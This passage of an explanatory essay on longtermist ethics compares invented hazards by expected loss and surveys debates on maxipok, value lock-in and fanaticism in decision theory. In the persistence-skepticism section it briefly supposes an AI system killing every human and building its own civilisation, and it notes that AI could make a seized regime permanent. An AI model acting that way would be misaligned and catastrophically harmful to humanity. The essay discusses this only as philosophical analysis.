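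However, a long future doesn't require the first claim to be true. Humanity could last for a million centuries if existential risk is already very low and remains so. Thorstad includes high present risk because many of the people he is criticising believe in it, but D depends on the chance of a long future by any route, which must be at least as high as the chance that all four claims are true.

Chappell says in the comments that he used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. The paper he was answering called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, which is no reason to give the hypothesis a negligible probability. Thorstad's 2022 version even called it "probably false", but that would still be compatible with 1%. Chappell also thinks the hypothesis is far more credible than endless carols. Another commenter suggests that the real dispute is over how low the credence should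 be, and would side with Chappell against a figure below 1 in 10,000.

Thorstad also argues that people can't use this reply indefinitely. Someone might allow a 1% chance that risk will fall, a 1% chance that the population will be large, and a 1% chance that a disputed moral assumption is true. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, D stays ahead of C after two such discounts but not after three. With $10^{52}$ lives, Bostrom's largest estimate, D would stay ahead even after 20. The people who can concede the most to Thorstad and still rank D above C are therefore those who accept the most speculative estimates of the future.

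Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the probability of a future always fell as fast as its size grew. One commenter, Arepo, replies that expected payoffs commonly shrink as the promised reward grows, and sees no reason why this should stop at astronomical sizes. Another, mhendric, notes that the argument for preventing extinction began with a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also needs a technology that can remove almost every other danger. This makes the argument less convincing to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible.

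### What would follow a narrow escape?

Even if a vast future is possible, preventing extinction may not make it much more likely. In the discussion that Mathers began, Vasco Grilo accepts that the yearly risk could become very low and the population very large. Even then, the value of preventing extinction depends on what happens instead. A shelter that keeps 1,000 people alive after a disaster prevents extinction for the moment, but they might all die ten years later. Most of the benefit of preventing extinction could then come from making the future slightly longer.

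If only one rescue in 100,000 led to a future of $10^{16}$ lives, and the rest added almost nothing beyond saving the 8 billion people alive now, D's expected loss would be:

$$10^{-6} \times (10^{11} + 8 \times 10^{9}) = 108{,}000$$

D would rank below C, even if everyone agreed that humanity could last for a billion years.

Humanity's chance of a long future after avoiding extinction depends on the hazard. If the hazard is a single event unrelated to other dangers, preventing it leaves humanity with the same prospects as if it had never existed, just as a young person who narrowly avoids being hit by a car can usually expect to live for decades. But if a safeguard stops one AI system from killing everyone while equally dangerous systems remain in use, the danger may soon return, and using the ordinary chance of a long future would overstate what the safeguard achieves.

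### If the future could be bad

All these calculations assume that future lives would be good on average. If they would be bad on average, extinction would prevent more harm than good, and a larger future would make extinction look better.

Future people might, for example, create enormous numbers of digital minds that suffer, or take animals to other planets where most of them live badly. One reason to expect a good future instead is that many more people try to create happiness than suffering. If the largest futures are the ones somebody deliberately plans, most of them may be good. What extinction would leave behind also matters, because wild animals would still suffer if all humans died.

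Suppose $10^{16}$ future lives would all be good, with probability $p$, or all be as bad as a good life is good. The expected loss from D, including the 8 billion people alive now, is:

$$10^{-6} \times \left[8 \times 10^{9} + (2p-1) \times 10^{16}\right]$$

| Chance that the future is good | Expected loss from D | Place of D |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 billion | First |
| 60% | 2 billion | First |
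| 51% | 200 million | First |
| 50% | 8,000 | Last |
| 49% | −200 million | Last, because extinction counts as a gain |

D ranks first until the probability that the future will be good falls to about 50%. The more lives are at stake, the more sudden this drop in rank. Background risk, by contrast, lowers D's expected loss gradually and can never make it negative.

The turning point depends on how much weight we give suffering. If a bad life counts ten times as much as a good one, $p$ has to be above about 91% for the future to be worth having. Some people think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. On that view, even a small chance of such suffering could outweigh everything good about the future, and making the future larger wouldn't help.

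A negative expected value would be a strong reason to improve the future. Raising $p$ from 50% to 51% would be worth $2 \times 10^{14}$ good lives, 20,000 times the expected loss from D when the future is certain to be good. A negative expected value would not make it right to let everyone die, since people alive now have claims that this calculation doesn't cover.

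## Does a vast future favour extinction over other lasting harms?

A larger future makes extinction and any other permanent harm worse in the same proportion. If AI left humanity alive but made every later century slightly worse, that loss would also grow with the number of people who lived through it. The size of the future is therefore a reason to rank extinction above harms that end, such as hazards A to C, but not above harms that last.

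### A fifth example hazard

Hazard E, whose numbers are also invented, has a 1% chance of happening. If it does, a small group uses AI to take power permanently, and the future loses 5% of its value. The expected loss is 1% of 5%, or 0.05% of the future's value. Hazard D's expected loss is one millionth of the future's value, so E's is 500 times as large, however many future lives there are.

| Future lives | Expected loss from C | From D | From E |
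|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{14}$ | 500,000 | $10^{8}$ | $5 \times 10^{10}$ |
| $10^{16}$ | 500,000 | $10^{10}$ | $5 \times 10^{12}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | 500,000 | $10^{18}$ | $5 \times 10^{20}$ |

The order is now E, D, C, A, B. Extinction needs a probability of 1 in 2,000 to tie with E, and assuming more future lives doesn't lower that figure. It needed only 1 in 20 billion to tie with C when the future held $10^{16}$ lives.

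Many published estimates of extinction from AI are well above 1 in 2,000. If the superforecasters' 0.38% were all for extinction, extinction's expected loss would be nearly eight times that of E. But a permanent seizure of power might also be more likely or worse than E. If it had a 10% chance of destroying 20% of the future's value, its expected loss would be 2% of that value, and extinction would need a probability of 2% to match it.

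Background risk shrinks both losses. In Thorstad's Simple Model with a 20% risk of extinction every century, the expected loss is 20 million lives from E and 50,000 from D, so E ranks first while D ties for last. (The ratio is 400 instead of 500 because E does its harm only if humanity gets through this century.)

### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, accept that effects on the far future matter most, but reject maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They divide the value of an action $x$ into two parts:

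$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

$P_x$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and $K_x$ is the expected value of the future if they take it and humanity avoids catastrophe. $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities for a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money. A future with a catastrophe is assigned a value of zero.

The first part, $(P_x - P_b)K_b$, is the action's "existential impact", from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, $P_x(K_x - K_b)$, is its "trajectory impact", from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the existential impact.

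MacAskill and Assadi use an imaginary choice about world government to show how this can go wrong. In their example, small terrorist groups can now kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and there is a 1% chance that one does so this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

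If the future without a world government has a value of 1 when humanity survives, the two options are worth:

- **No world government:** $0.99 \times 1 = 0.99$
- **World government:** $1 \times 0.95 = 0.95$

Forming the government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Maxipok recommends it even though it makes the future worse by 0.04 overall.

The result depends on the danger being brief. If the same 1% risk returned every century and only a world government could remove it, the chance of surviving six centuries without such a government would be about 94%. Once the danger lasts that long, the government is the better choice, provided most of the future's value lies in later centuries. The example therefore works best for a danger that people expect to control soon by other means.

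### Why maxipok needs Dichotomy

In a 2013 reply to an earlier critic, Bostrom said that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He accepted that it is less useful if their value varies continuously. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise with a claim they call Dichotomy: almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action can move the future out of these two groups.

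If Dichotomy is true, the world government can't reduce the future's value by 5%. Humanity would either reach a future close to the best or end up with one worth almost nothing, and the second outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

Maxipok also requires differences within each group to be small, but how small depends on how much an action reduces risk. When a choice changes the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, differences of less than 1% between good futures can't make maxipok favour the wrong option. Removing hazard D changes that chance by only one in a million, so maxipok is reliable in that case only if the good futures people can choose between differ by less than about one part in a million.

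Even with Dichotomy, extinction doesn't automatically come first, because the worthless group also includes the existential catastrophes that people would survive.

### Would good societies converge?

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good society will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to the way a planet's gravity pulls any object that comes close enough into orbit or a collision. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

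Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The future could then have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted.

A more optimistic argument is that people become more generous when they are extremely rich. Suppose someone spends $x$ on personal comforts and $y$ on moral aims, with total utility:

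$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

Each extra unit of comfort adds less to $f$ than the one before, while $g$ rises at a constant rate. If $f(x) = \ln x$ and $g(y) = y/1000$, the person spends the first 1,000 units on comforts and everything after that on moral aims. With a million units, they would spend 99.9% on moral aims, despite caring about those aims only slightly.

The argument shows that most resources would go to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy, but those desires need not be moral. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to own more galaxies than a rival. People with moral aims could also be mistaken about what is good, and use their galaxies to build ever more temples to their god.

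Behaviour today gives the argument little support. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which also published MacAskill and Assadi's paper, puts the world's billionaire wealth at about \$16 trillion. A 5% real return would yield \$800 billion a year, but billionaires give away only about \$50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence about how people millions of times richer would behave, as Forethought recognises.

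People already agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has them, people who value pleasure above all might prefer a life of uniform bliss, which those who value satisfying varied desires could find nearly worthless. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning without making everyone want the same thing.

Forethought also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't act on them. If they don't, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same detailed view. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness could disagree about which experiences to create.

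MacAskill now thinks that if humanity survives, the future will have, on average, 5–10% of the value it could have. In an earlier book he put the figure below 1%. An average of 10% would be compatible with Dichotomy if survivors had a 10% chance of an almost perfect future and otherwise got one worth almost nothing. But then most existential catastrophes would be ones that people survived, and raising that chance from 10% to 11% would do about as much good as cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

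### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could also be true if a few ways of using resources were vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that didn't make valorium would achieve almost no value compared with one that did.

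The bar is a factor of 1,000 between the best uses and the average of the other likely uses that do some good. The comparison has to be with likely uses, not all possible ones. Car companies make working cars because they are trying to, even though almost every possible arrangement of metal would fail to be one.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that a few experiences are far more intense than the rest. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasant feelings may follow a similar pattern.

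MacAskill and Assadi suggest asking yourself whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so someone who prefers the ten years doesn't seem to think that the best possible experience is 1,200 times as good as the best they have had.

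But people didn't evolve to feel as much happiness as possible, so other minds might have experiences that nobody today can imagine. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether the best uses are this much better. They also reject a defence of Dichotomy based on an upper limit to value.

### Divided resources

Their main objection holds even if valorium is a million times better than anything else. Different groups could control different parts of space, and only some might make valorium. If those groups control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and raising their share to 31% raises that to about 31%. A small change in who holds power when space settlement begins could therefore change the future's value slightly but permanently.

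One commenter on the paper replies that dividing space among very many groups would make most futures similar in value, because the differences between groups would average out. For example, if 10,000 groups of equal size each had an independent 10% chance of making valorium, nearly all futures would have between 9% and 11% of the possible value. But this would not restore Dichotomy, because raising every group's chance from 10% to 10.5% would still make the average future 5% better without preventing a catastrophe.

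Trade is a more serious problem for MacAskill and Assadi's objection. Forethought gives the example of two groups, one that wants a pleasant human society and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, and another that wants as many happy lives as possible and takes the remaining galaxies. Both could get nearly everything they want. If such bargains were common, more futures would be close to the best, but Forethought thinks they would work only under the right conditions.

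### Uncertainty about Dichotomy

Nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging a two-peaked distribution with a more even one fills in the gap between the peaks. For the world-government choice, suppose that the government would do no lasting harm if Dichotomy is true and would cost the future 5% of its value if it is false. If $q$ is the probability that Dichotomy is true, the government is the better choice when:

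$$1 - 0.05(1-q) > 0.99$$

This requires $q$ to be above 80%. A person who merely thinks Dichotomy more likely than not should still reject the government.

This assumes that the same amount is at stake whether or not Dichotomy is true. If the future were worth ten times as much when Dichotomy is true, preventing extinction would matter ten times as much in that case, and $q$ would only have to exceed about 29%. A supporter of maxipok could then accept that Dichotomy is probably false and still act as if it were true.

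MacAskill and Assadi reply that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value across moral theories. Some methods make the best future equally good on every theory, while others make it better on theories that give enormous value to valorium. They argue that the second kind leads to an absurd result. A theory on which valorium is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses would outweigh one on which it is ten times better, a theory with a factor of 100,000 would outweigh both, and so on without end.

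### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom never claimed that maxipok was more than a rule of thumb, so an exception doesn't refute it. Cotton-Barratt makes this objection in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, and says that people should judge maxipok by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules they might use. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger version than Bostrom would have accepted. In his view, they show that better actions can exist, but not that people who looked for those actions would do better than people who followed maxipok.

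MacAskill and Assadi suggest that governments could put expiry dates on major treaties so that later generations have to renew them, temporarily ban claims on resources in space, or prevent any one country or company from controlling the most powerful AI. They recommend working on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Hazard E would fall short, because even removing it completely would add only 0.05%.

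Improving the future may also be harder than preventing extinction. MacAskill (2025) says in *Introducing Better Futures* that making surviving futures better is a larger and more neglected problem than making survival more likely, but probably a less tractable one. In the example, one unit of effort removes a millionth of D's probability. E's expected loss is 500 times larger, so a unit spent on E would do as much good if it removed one part in 500 million of E's probability.

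Some ways of preventing E could also make extinction more likely, for example by leaving dangerous weapons in more hands. If preventing E raised the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, the future would be no better overall.

Cotton-Barratt's other objection is that severe lock-in already counts as an existential catastrophe. "Lock-in" means civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins with predictable bad effects would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. He allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't.

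This may keep maxipok defensible, but it puts extinction further behind in the example. If hazard E removed 90% of the future's value instead of 5%, its expected loss would be 9,000 times that of D. Someone who followed maxipok would then try to prevent concentrated power first, unless extinction was much easier to prevent.

### Would the harm last?

Hazard E outranks D only if its effects last for a very long time. Bostrom's lowest estimate allows for a billion people at a time over a billion years. If the regime in E lasted 1,000 years and had no effects afterwards, its expected loss would be 5 million lives, ten times that of C but only 1/2,000 of D's. To match D, it would have to last 2 million years. A larger future favours extinction over a harm that fades, because such a harm affects a smaller share of it.

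However, E's expected loss can be at least as large as D's even if the regime is unlikely to last. A 1 in 500 chance that its harm is permanent is enough, even if the harm otherwise disappears at once.

MacAskill and Assadi call the view that everything short of extinction eventually stops mattering "persistence skepticism". They point out that even this view would support only maximising the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives, rather than maxipok. If an AI system killed every human and built its own civilisation, that civilisation would count as descended from ours, so the view would give no priority to stopping the AI.

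They also think the view is wrong, because advanced AI could make institutions permanent. Human rulers die and their successors change their minds. An AI system ordered to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check later versions against the original. Even a ten-year dictatorship might matter if the dictator used that time to secure another twenty years in power, and then gained access to such a system.

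Space settlement could have a similar effect. The distances between stars may make a settled star system very hard to conquer, even for a much stronger attacker. Whoever reached each system first might then keep it indefinitely, along with whatever values they brought.

MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. At equal probabilities, extinction would still have 20 times the expected loss of a lock-in that removes 5% of the future. E comes first because it is assumed to be 10,000 times as likely as D. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) calls it fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will let people affect the future permanently, though he says in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he isn't very confident.

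An AI that enforced a constitution would still have to learn about a changing world, and new evidence could change how it interpreted its instructions. Over millions of years, even rare changes of this kind could end a regime that looked permanent.

A lasting effect also gives people a reason to act only if they can change it. *Past and future trajectory changes* sets three conditions for a trajectory change: the event's effects must be extremely long-lasting, it must not be something that would soon have happened anyway, and it must matter morally. The second condition is easier to meet for some kinds of lock-in than for others. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the term covers two very different processes: an immortal power taking over the world and preventing any change, and groups competing until the values best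 suited to survival become the most common. People might prevent a takeover like the one in E by stopping a particular group, but competition could produce much the same values whoever was ahead at the start.

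## Is it reasonable to let a very small probability decide?

Suppose $10^{16}$ future lives are at stake and someone can prevent only one of hazards A and D. If they go by expected loss, they will choose D. They will then have a 999,999 in a million chance of preventing nothing, while A will certainly do harm equal to 100,000 deaths. Whether this choice is reasonable depends on how far a larger benefit can make up for a smaller chance of achieving it.

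### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero and any finite value $v$, there is a finite value $V$ so large that a chance $\varepsilon$ of getting $V$ is better than getting $v$ for certain.

Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom published as a short dialogue in 2009, makes letting a very small probability decide look foolish. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. You might think there is only a 1 in $10^{15}$ chance that he can and will deliver. But if he promises $10^{20}$ extra days of happy life, handing over the wallet gains you 100,000 expected days. If you lower your estimate, he can easily promise more.

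The choice between A and D has the same form, with $v = 100{,}000$ lives, $\varepsilon$ = one in a million and $V = 10^{16}$ lives. However, the stakes in D come from estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable, not from a stranger's word. Someone can also reject fanaticism and still put D first, because fanaticism is a claim about every probability, however small. A person who refused all gambles at odds worse than one in a billion would not be a fanatic, but could still choose D.

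Fanaticism alone doesn't put D first either. It implies only that some number of lives would be large enough, and expected value theory is needed to set the threshold at $10^{11}$. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a more extreme example based on Bostrom's figures, in which someone lets 100,000 people die to cut existential risk by one part in $10^{24}$.

### The deathbed tickets

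It is hard to find a principled point at which to stop trading a little probability for a much larger payoff. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. You accept, and he then offers 100 years at a probability another 0.1% lower. Every further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%.

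| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 90% |
| 1,000 | $10^{1{,}000}$ | 37% |
| 10,000 | $10^{10{,}000}$ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | Less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |

Each trade looks worthwhile on its own, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive implications.

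| Type of theory | What it implies about the tickets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | The last ticket is better than the first | The belief that a near-hopeless gamble can't be better than a good thing that is certain |
| Timid | At least one of the trades is not an improvement | The belief that a vast gain can make up for a slight loss of probability |
| Non-transitive | Every trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first | The rule that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z |

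If a theory isn't timid, it always ranks another ticket above the one you hold. If it is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket in a series of such trades above the first, which makes it reckless. Recklessness is almost the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. Theories that cap value are timid, as are those that ignore very small probabilities.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of both faults. It would be too timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you might win tomorrow's lottery.

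Giving up transitivity is little help in ranking hazards. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, but X doesn't rank above Z, the three can't form an ordered list.

Timidity has a less obvious problem, which Beckstead and Thomas illustrate with a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and saves 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% risk of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. This change is clearly worth making. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, leaving the risk of a fault at 1%, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves $10^{1003}$ lives if it works and none if it has the fault. The chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%, yet a timid theory could imply that the original machine was at least as good. Every timid theory has to reject some chain of improvements like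 this one.

However, the tickets give only weak support for ranking D above A. Moving from 100,000 lives for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of $10^{16}$ lives multiplies the payoff by $10^{11}$, or 11 tenfold increases. Each increase would have to cut the probability by about 72%, compared with 0.1% in each of the devil's trades. Someone could accept all of the devil's trades and still refuse these larger cuts, which are attractive only if value counts in proportion to probability.

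The same problem arises with losses. A person who is reckless about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. A person who is timid about them would sometimes refuse to make suffering vastly shorter if that made it slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to defend here. This may favour D if the lives that extinction prevents count as losses, but with a different baseline they could count as a gain that never arrives.

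### The case for fanaticism

The usual argument for fanaticism is that it follows from expected value theory, so the argument gives people who reject that theory no reason to accept fanaticism. Wilkinson tries to defend fanaticism from weaker assumptions, and starts by addressing the objection that it is absurd.

He replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Someone who treats 1% as zero can't reliably judge gambles with a 1 in a million chance. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is true.

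Another objection, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that maximising expected value gives better results only in the long run, and a human life is too short for gambles at tiny odds to average out. Wilkinson answers that the state of the world depends on the decisions of countless people, so even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value consistently across a long series of decisions.

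These replies work better for separate gambles than for hazard D. If a million groups each take a different one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all work on preventing D, they share a single chance, and probably none of them achieves anything.

Wilkinson's next argument is about scale. Take someone who thinks that no prize at odds of one in a billion is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Would a large enough prize at those odds be better than saving ten lives for certain? There are two possible answers:

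- **Yes.** If we then multiply every number of lives by 100, the sure option saves 1,000 lives and the gamble is no longer better. The order has changed even though both options grew in the same proportion.
- **No, nor better than any smaller benefit.** Somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must then be two almost identical probabilities with a gulf between them. No prize at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

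Wilkinson thinks both answers are worse than fanaticism. The first seems easier to accept, since a person might reasonably take fewer risks when more lives depend on the result. He objects that such caution makes sense for money, because the first dollar is worth more to its owner than the thousandth, but not for lives of equal worth.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes a rule called stochastic dominance, which is much weaker than expected value theory. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, a lottery with a two-in-three chance of saving at least one life and a one-in-three chance of saving two dominates a lottery with a one-in-two chance of saving one.

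Considered alone, neither A nor D dominates, because preventing A is more likely to save at least 100,000 lives and preventing D is more likely to save more than that. But the total value of the world also includes everything nobody can affect, such as life on other planets, and we know very little about how much of that there is.

That uncertainty can settle which hazard is better to prevent. Suppose it follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, with a scale of $10^{11}$ lives. Preventing A shifts the whole curve by 100,000 lives, a tiny distance on this scale. This adds about 1 in 3 million to the chance that the world's total value exceeds the middle of the original curve. Preventing D adds 1 in 2 million, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of lifting the total far above the middle, and the total would otherwise be below the middle half the time. Preventing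 D also adds more at every other level, so it now dominates preventing A.

Wilkinson gives a sufficient condition for this result. If the prize is large enough, the gamble dominates whenever the scale of the Cauchy distribution is at least:

$$\frac{v}{\varepsilon}$$

For A and D this is 100,000 divided by one in a million, or $10^{11}$ lives. If the probability were one in $10^{24}$, as in Russell's example, it would be $10^{29}$. Tarsney's rule allows people to choose either option when the uncertainty is too narrow for either to dominate. It therefore gives the same answer as expected value theory at moderate probabilities but allows either choice at very small ones.

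According to Wilkinson, Tarsney believes that our actual uncertainty is wide enough to justify many gambles with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably much lower. His reason is that the number of inhabited planets is so uncertain. Hazard D's probability falls within that range, but the lowest probability that justifies a gamble also depends on how much good the safe option would do.

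Russell points out that this rule leaves a great many options impossible to compare. He also calls its rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, since the rule implies only that an extreme gamble isn't better than a safe option, not that it's worse. The rule makes the order of A and D depend on ignorance about life on distant planets. If astronomers discovered exactly how much life the universe contains, the argument for preferring D would disappear.

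Wilkinson turns this oddity into his main argument for fanaticism. His example is the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. Someone who isn't a fanatic might think a given gamble is no better than a safe option. If they are uncertain enough about how well life went in the Indus Valley, stochastic dominance requires them to prefer the gamble. But they also know that if they spent years studying the subject and found the answer, they would go back to thinking the gamble no better, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson considers it deeply irrational to hold a preference you know you would drop if you learned more. A fanatic avoids this particular problem by preferring the gamble both before and after the research, provided the prize is large enough.

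### Why Russell is not persuaded

Russell shows that fanatics have the same kind of problem. Fanaticism implies that for any prize, there is a much larger one that is worth having even at a one-half chance. A quarter chance of some still larger prize is better than getting that one for certain, an eighth chance of another is better again, and so on without end. A gamble that offers all these prizes at these odds is better than any prize it could give.

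If X and Y are independent gambles of this kind and Y's prizes are all slightly larger, Y is better than X by stochastic dominance. But the gamble X is better than any prize Y could yield. A fanatic therefore prefers Y to X while knowing that they would drop this preference as soon as they learned which prize Y yielded. If Wilkinson's complaint about the Indus Valley is sound as a general principle, it rules out fanaticism too.

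In a related argument, Beckstead and Thomas object that timid theories make choices on Earth depend on what happens in distant galaxies, even when nobody on Earth can affect it. Russell replies with a game, W, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. W creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Games X and Y have the same odds as W but always create one fewer life, so W is better than either. If distant events don't matter, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

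However, the results of X and Y can be linked with one extra coin:

| Extra coin | Lives from X | Lives from Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | Twice W, minus 1 | Twice W |
| Tails | Twice W, minus 1 | 1 | Twice W |

X and Y each still have the right odds, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. The two pairs are therefore equally good, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that the pair of Ws is better. If only the number of happy lives matters, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance has to let distant events affect some choices.

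All of these problems come from gambles with infinitely many possible results, while hazard D has only two. Russell finds that the principle about distant events, if restricted to gambles with finitely many results, is consistent with stochastic dominance and again supports fanaticism. He doubts that this rescues the argument, because the reason to believe the restricted principle was that distant events never matter, which turned out to be false. He claims only that it is too early to be confident whether fanaticism is true or false.

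Infinite stakes also create a more practical problem for fanatics who want to put extinction first. Beckstead and Thomas show that under weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Wilkinson accepts this and concludes that funding research with a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in $10^{100}$, of creating infinitely many happy lives is better than preventing one death from malaria for certain. By the same reasoning, a hazard with a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of preventing infinitely many good lives would rank above one with a 10% chance of losing $10^{16}$ lives. Extinction could still come first, but only if it were the most likely way to lose an infinite future, and the estimate of $10^{16}$ lives would not affect the ranking.

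The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead regards decision theory as an optional tool that fails when the values involved are huge, and he thinks people have no obligation to follow it there. Expected value has proved useful for insurance and other frequent choices, where people can check how well it works, but nobody can check it against a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10^{16}$ lives. People who don't use decision theory in such cases still have to decide how much to spend on A and on D. By Beckstead and Thomas's definition, a person who declines to say whether some of the devil's trades are improvements also counts as timid, and has to explain why a vast gain doesn't justify a slight risk.

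Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) continued the debate over Wilkinson's paper in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*, the journal that had published Wilkinson's paper.

### Improbable hazards and small effects

Few of these arguments apply to a hazard that is fairly likely. If AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, ranking extinction above A doesn't rely on a tiny probability. One donor's chance of preventing extinction may still be tiny, but that is because the donor's contribution is small.

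Russell gives the example of Kayla, who has a slight cough. It is probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday party in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. This is sensible even though it will probably achieve nothing. He later mentions taking money that could prevent thousands of malaria cases and using it to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe very slightly. The reduction could be slight because the catastrophe is improbable or because one person can do little about it.

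The difference shows when many people act together. In the table below, the first two people have exactly the same chance of preventing extinction.

| Chance of extinction | Share of the risk one person can remove | Chance that this person prevents it | Chance that 10,000 such people prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (D) | All of it | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1% |
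| 1 in a million (D) | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million |

However much help it gets, work on D has at most a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, whereas each person working on the 10% hazard contributes a small part of an effort that could well matter.

Voting is an ordinary example of a small contribution. A voter might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election. If the better government would prevent 100,000 deaths, the vote saves 0.01 lives in expectation, which is well worth half an hour. The vote will almost certainly change nothing, but hardly anyone would call casting it fanatical, because the voters together are certain to decide who wins.

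Safety engineering is an imperfect analogy for preventing extinction because its small risks are repeated many times. If a fault would cause one crash in every 10 million flights, repairing it makes almost no difference to any particular flight. But over 50 million flights, the fault would cause five crashes on average, with a 99% chance of at least one, so an engineer who repairs it can be nearly sure of saving lives. Someone working to prevent extinction has no such assurance, because extinction can happen only once.

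Whether a donor to AI safety resembles a voter therefore depends on what all the donors can achieve together. If the risk is 3% and \$1 billion removes a hundredth of it, a \$100 donation has about a 1 in 33 billion chance of preventing extinction, and the whole \$1 billion has about a 1 in 3,300 chance. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% risk, which lowers the chance for the whole sum to 1 in 100,000. These odds are much better than D's but far worse than an electorate's. The comparison with voting would be close if a larger effort could remove, say, half of a 3% risk.

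Even then, a donor who considers only their own chance of success would see no difference between the first two rows of the table. To support work on the 10% hazard but not on D, they would have to judge their donation as part of what everyone contributes. Many people already think about voting this way, but this rule differs from expected value theory, which gives both donations the same score.

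## What does bounded utility do to the order?

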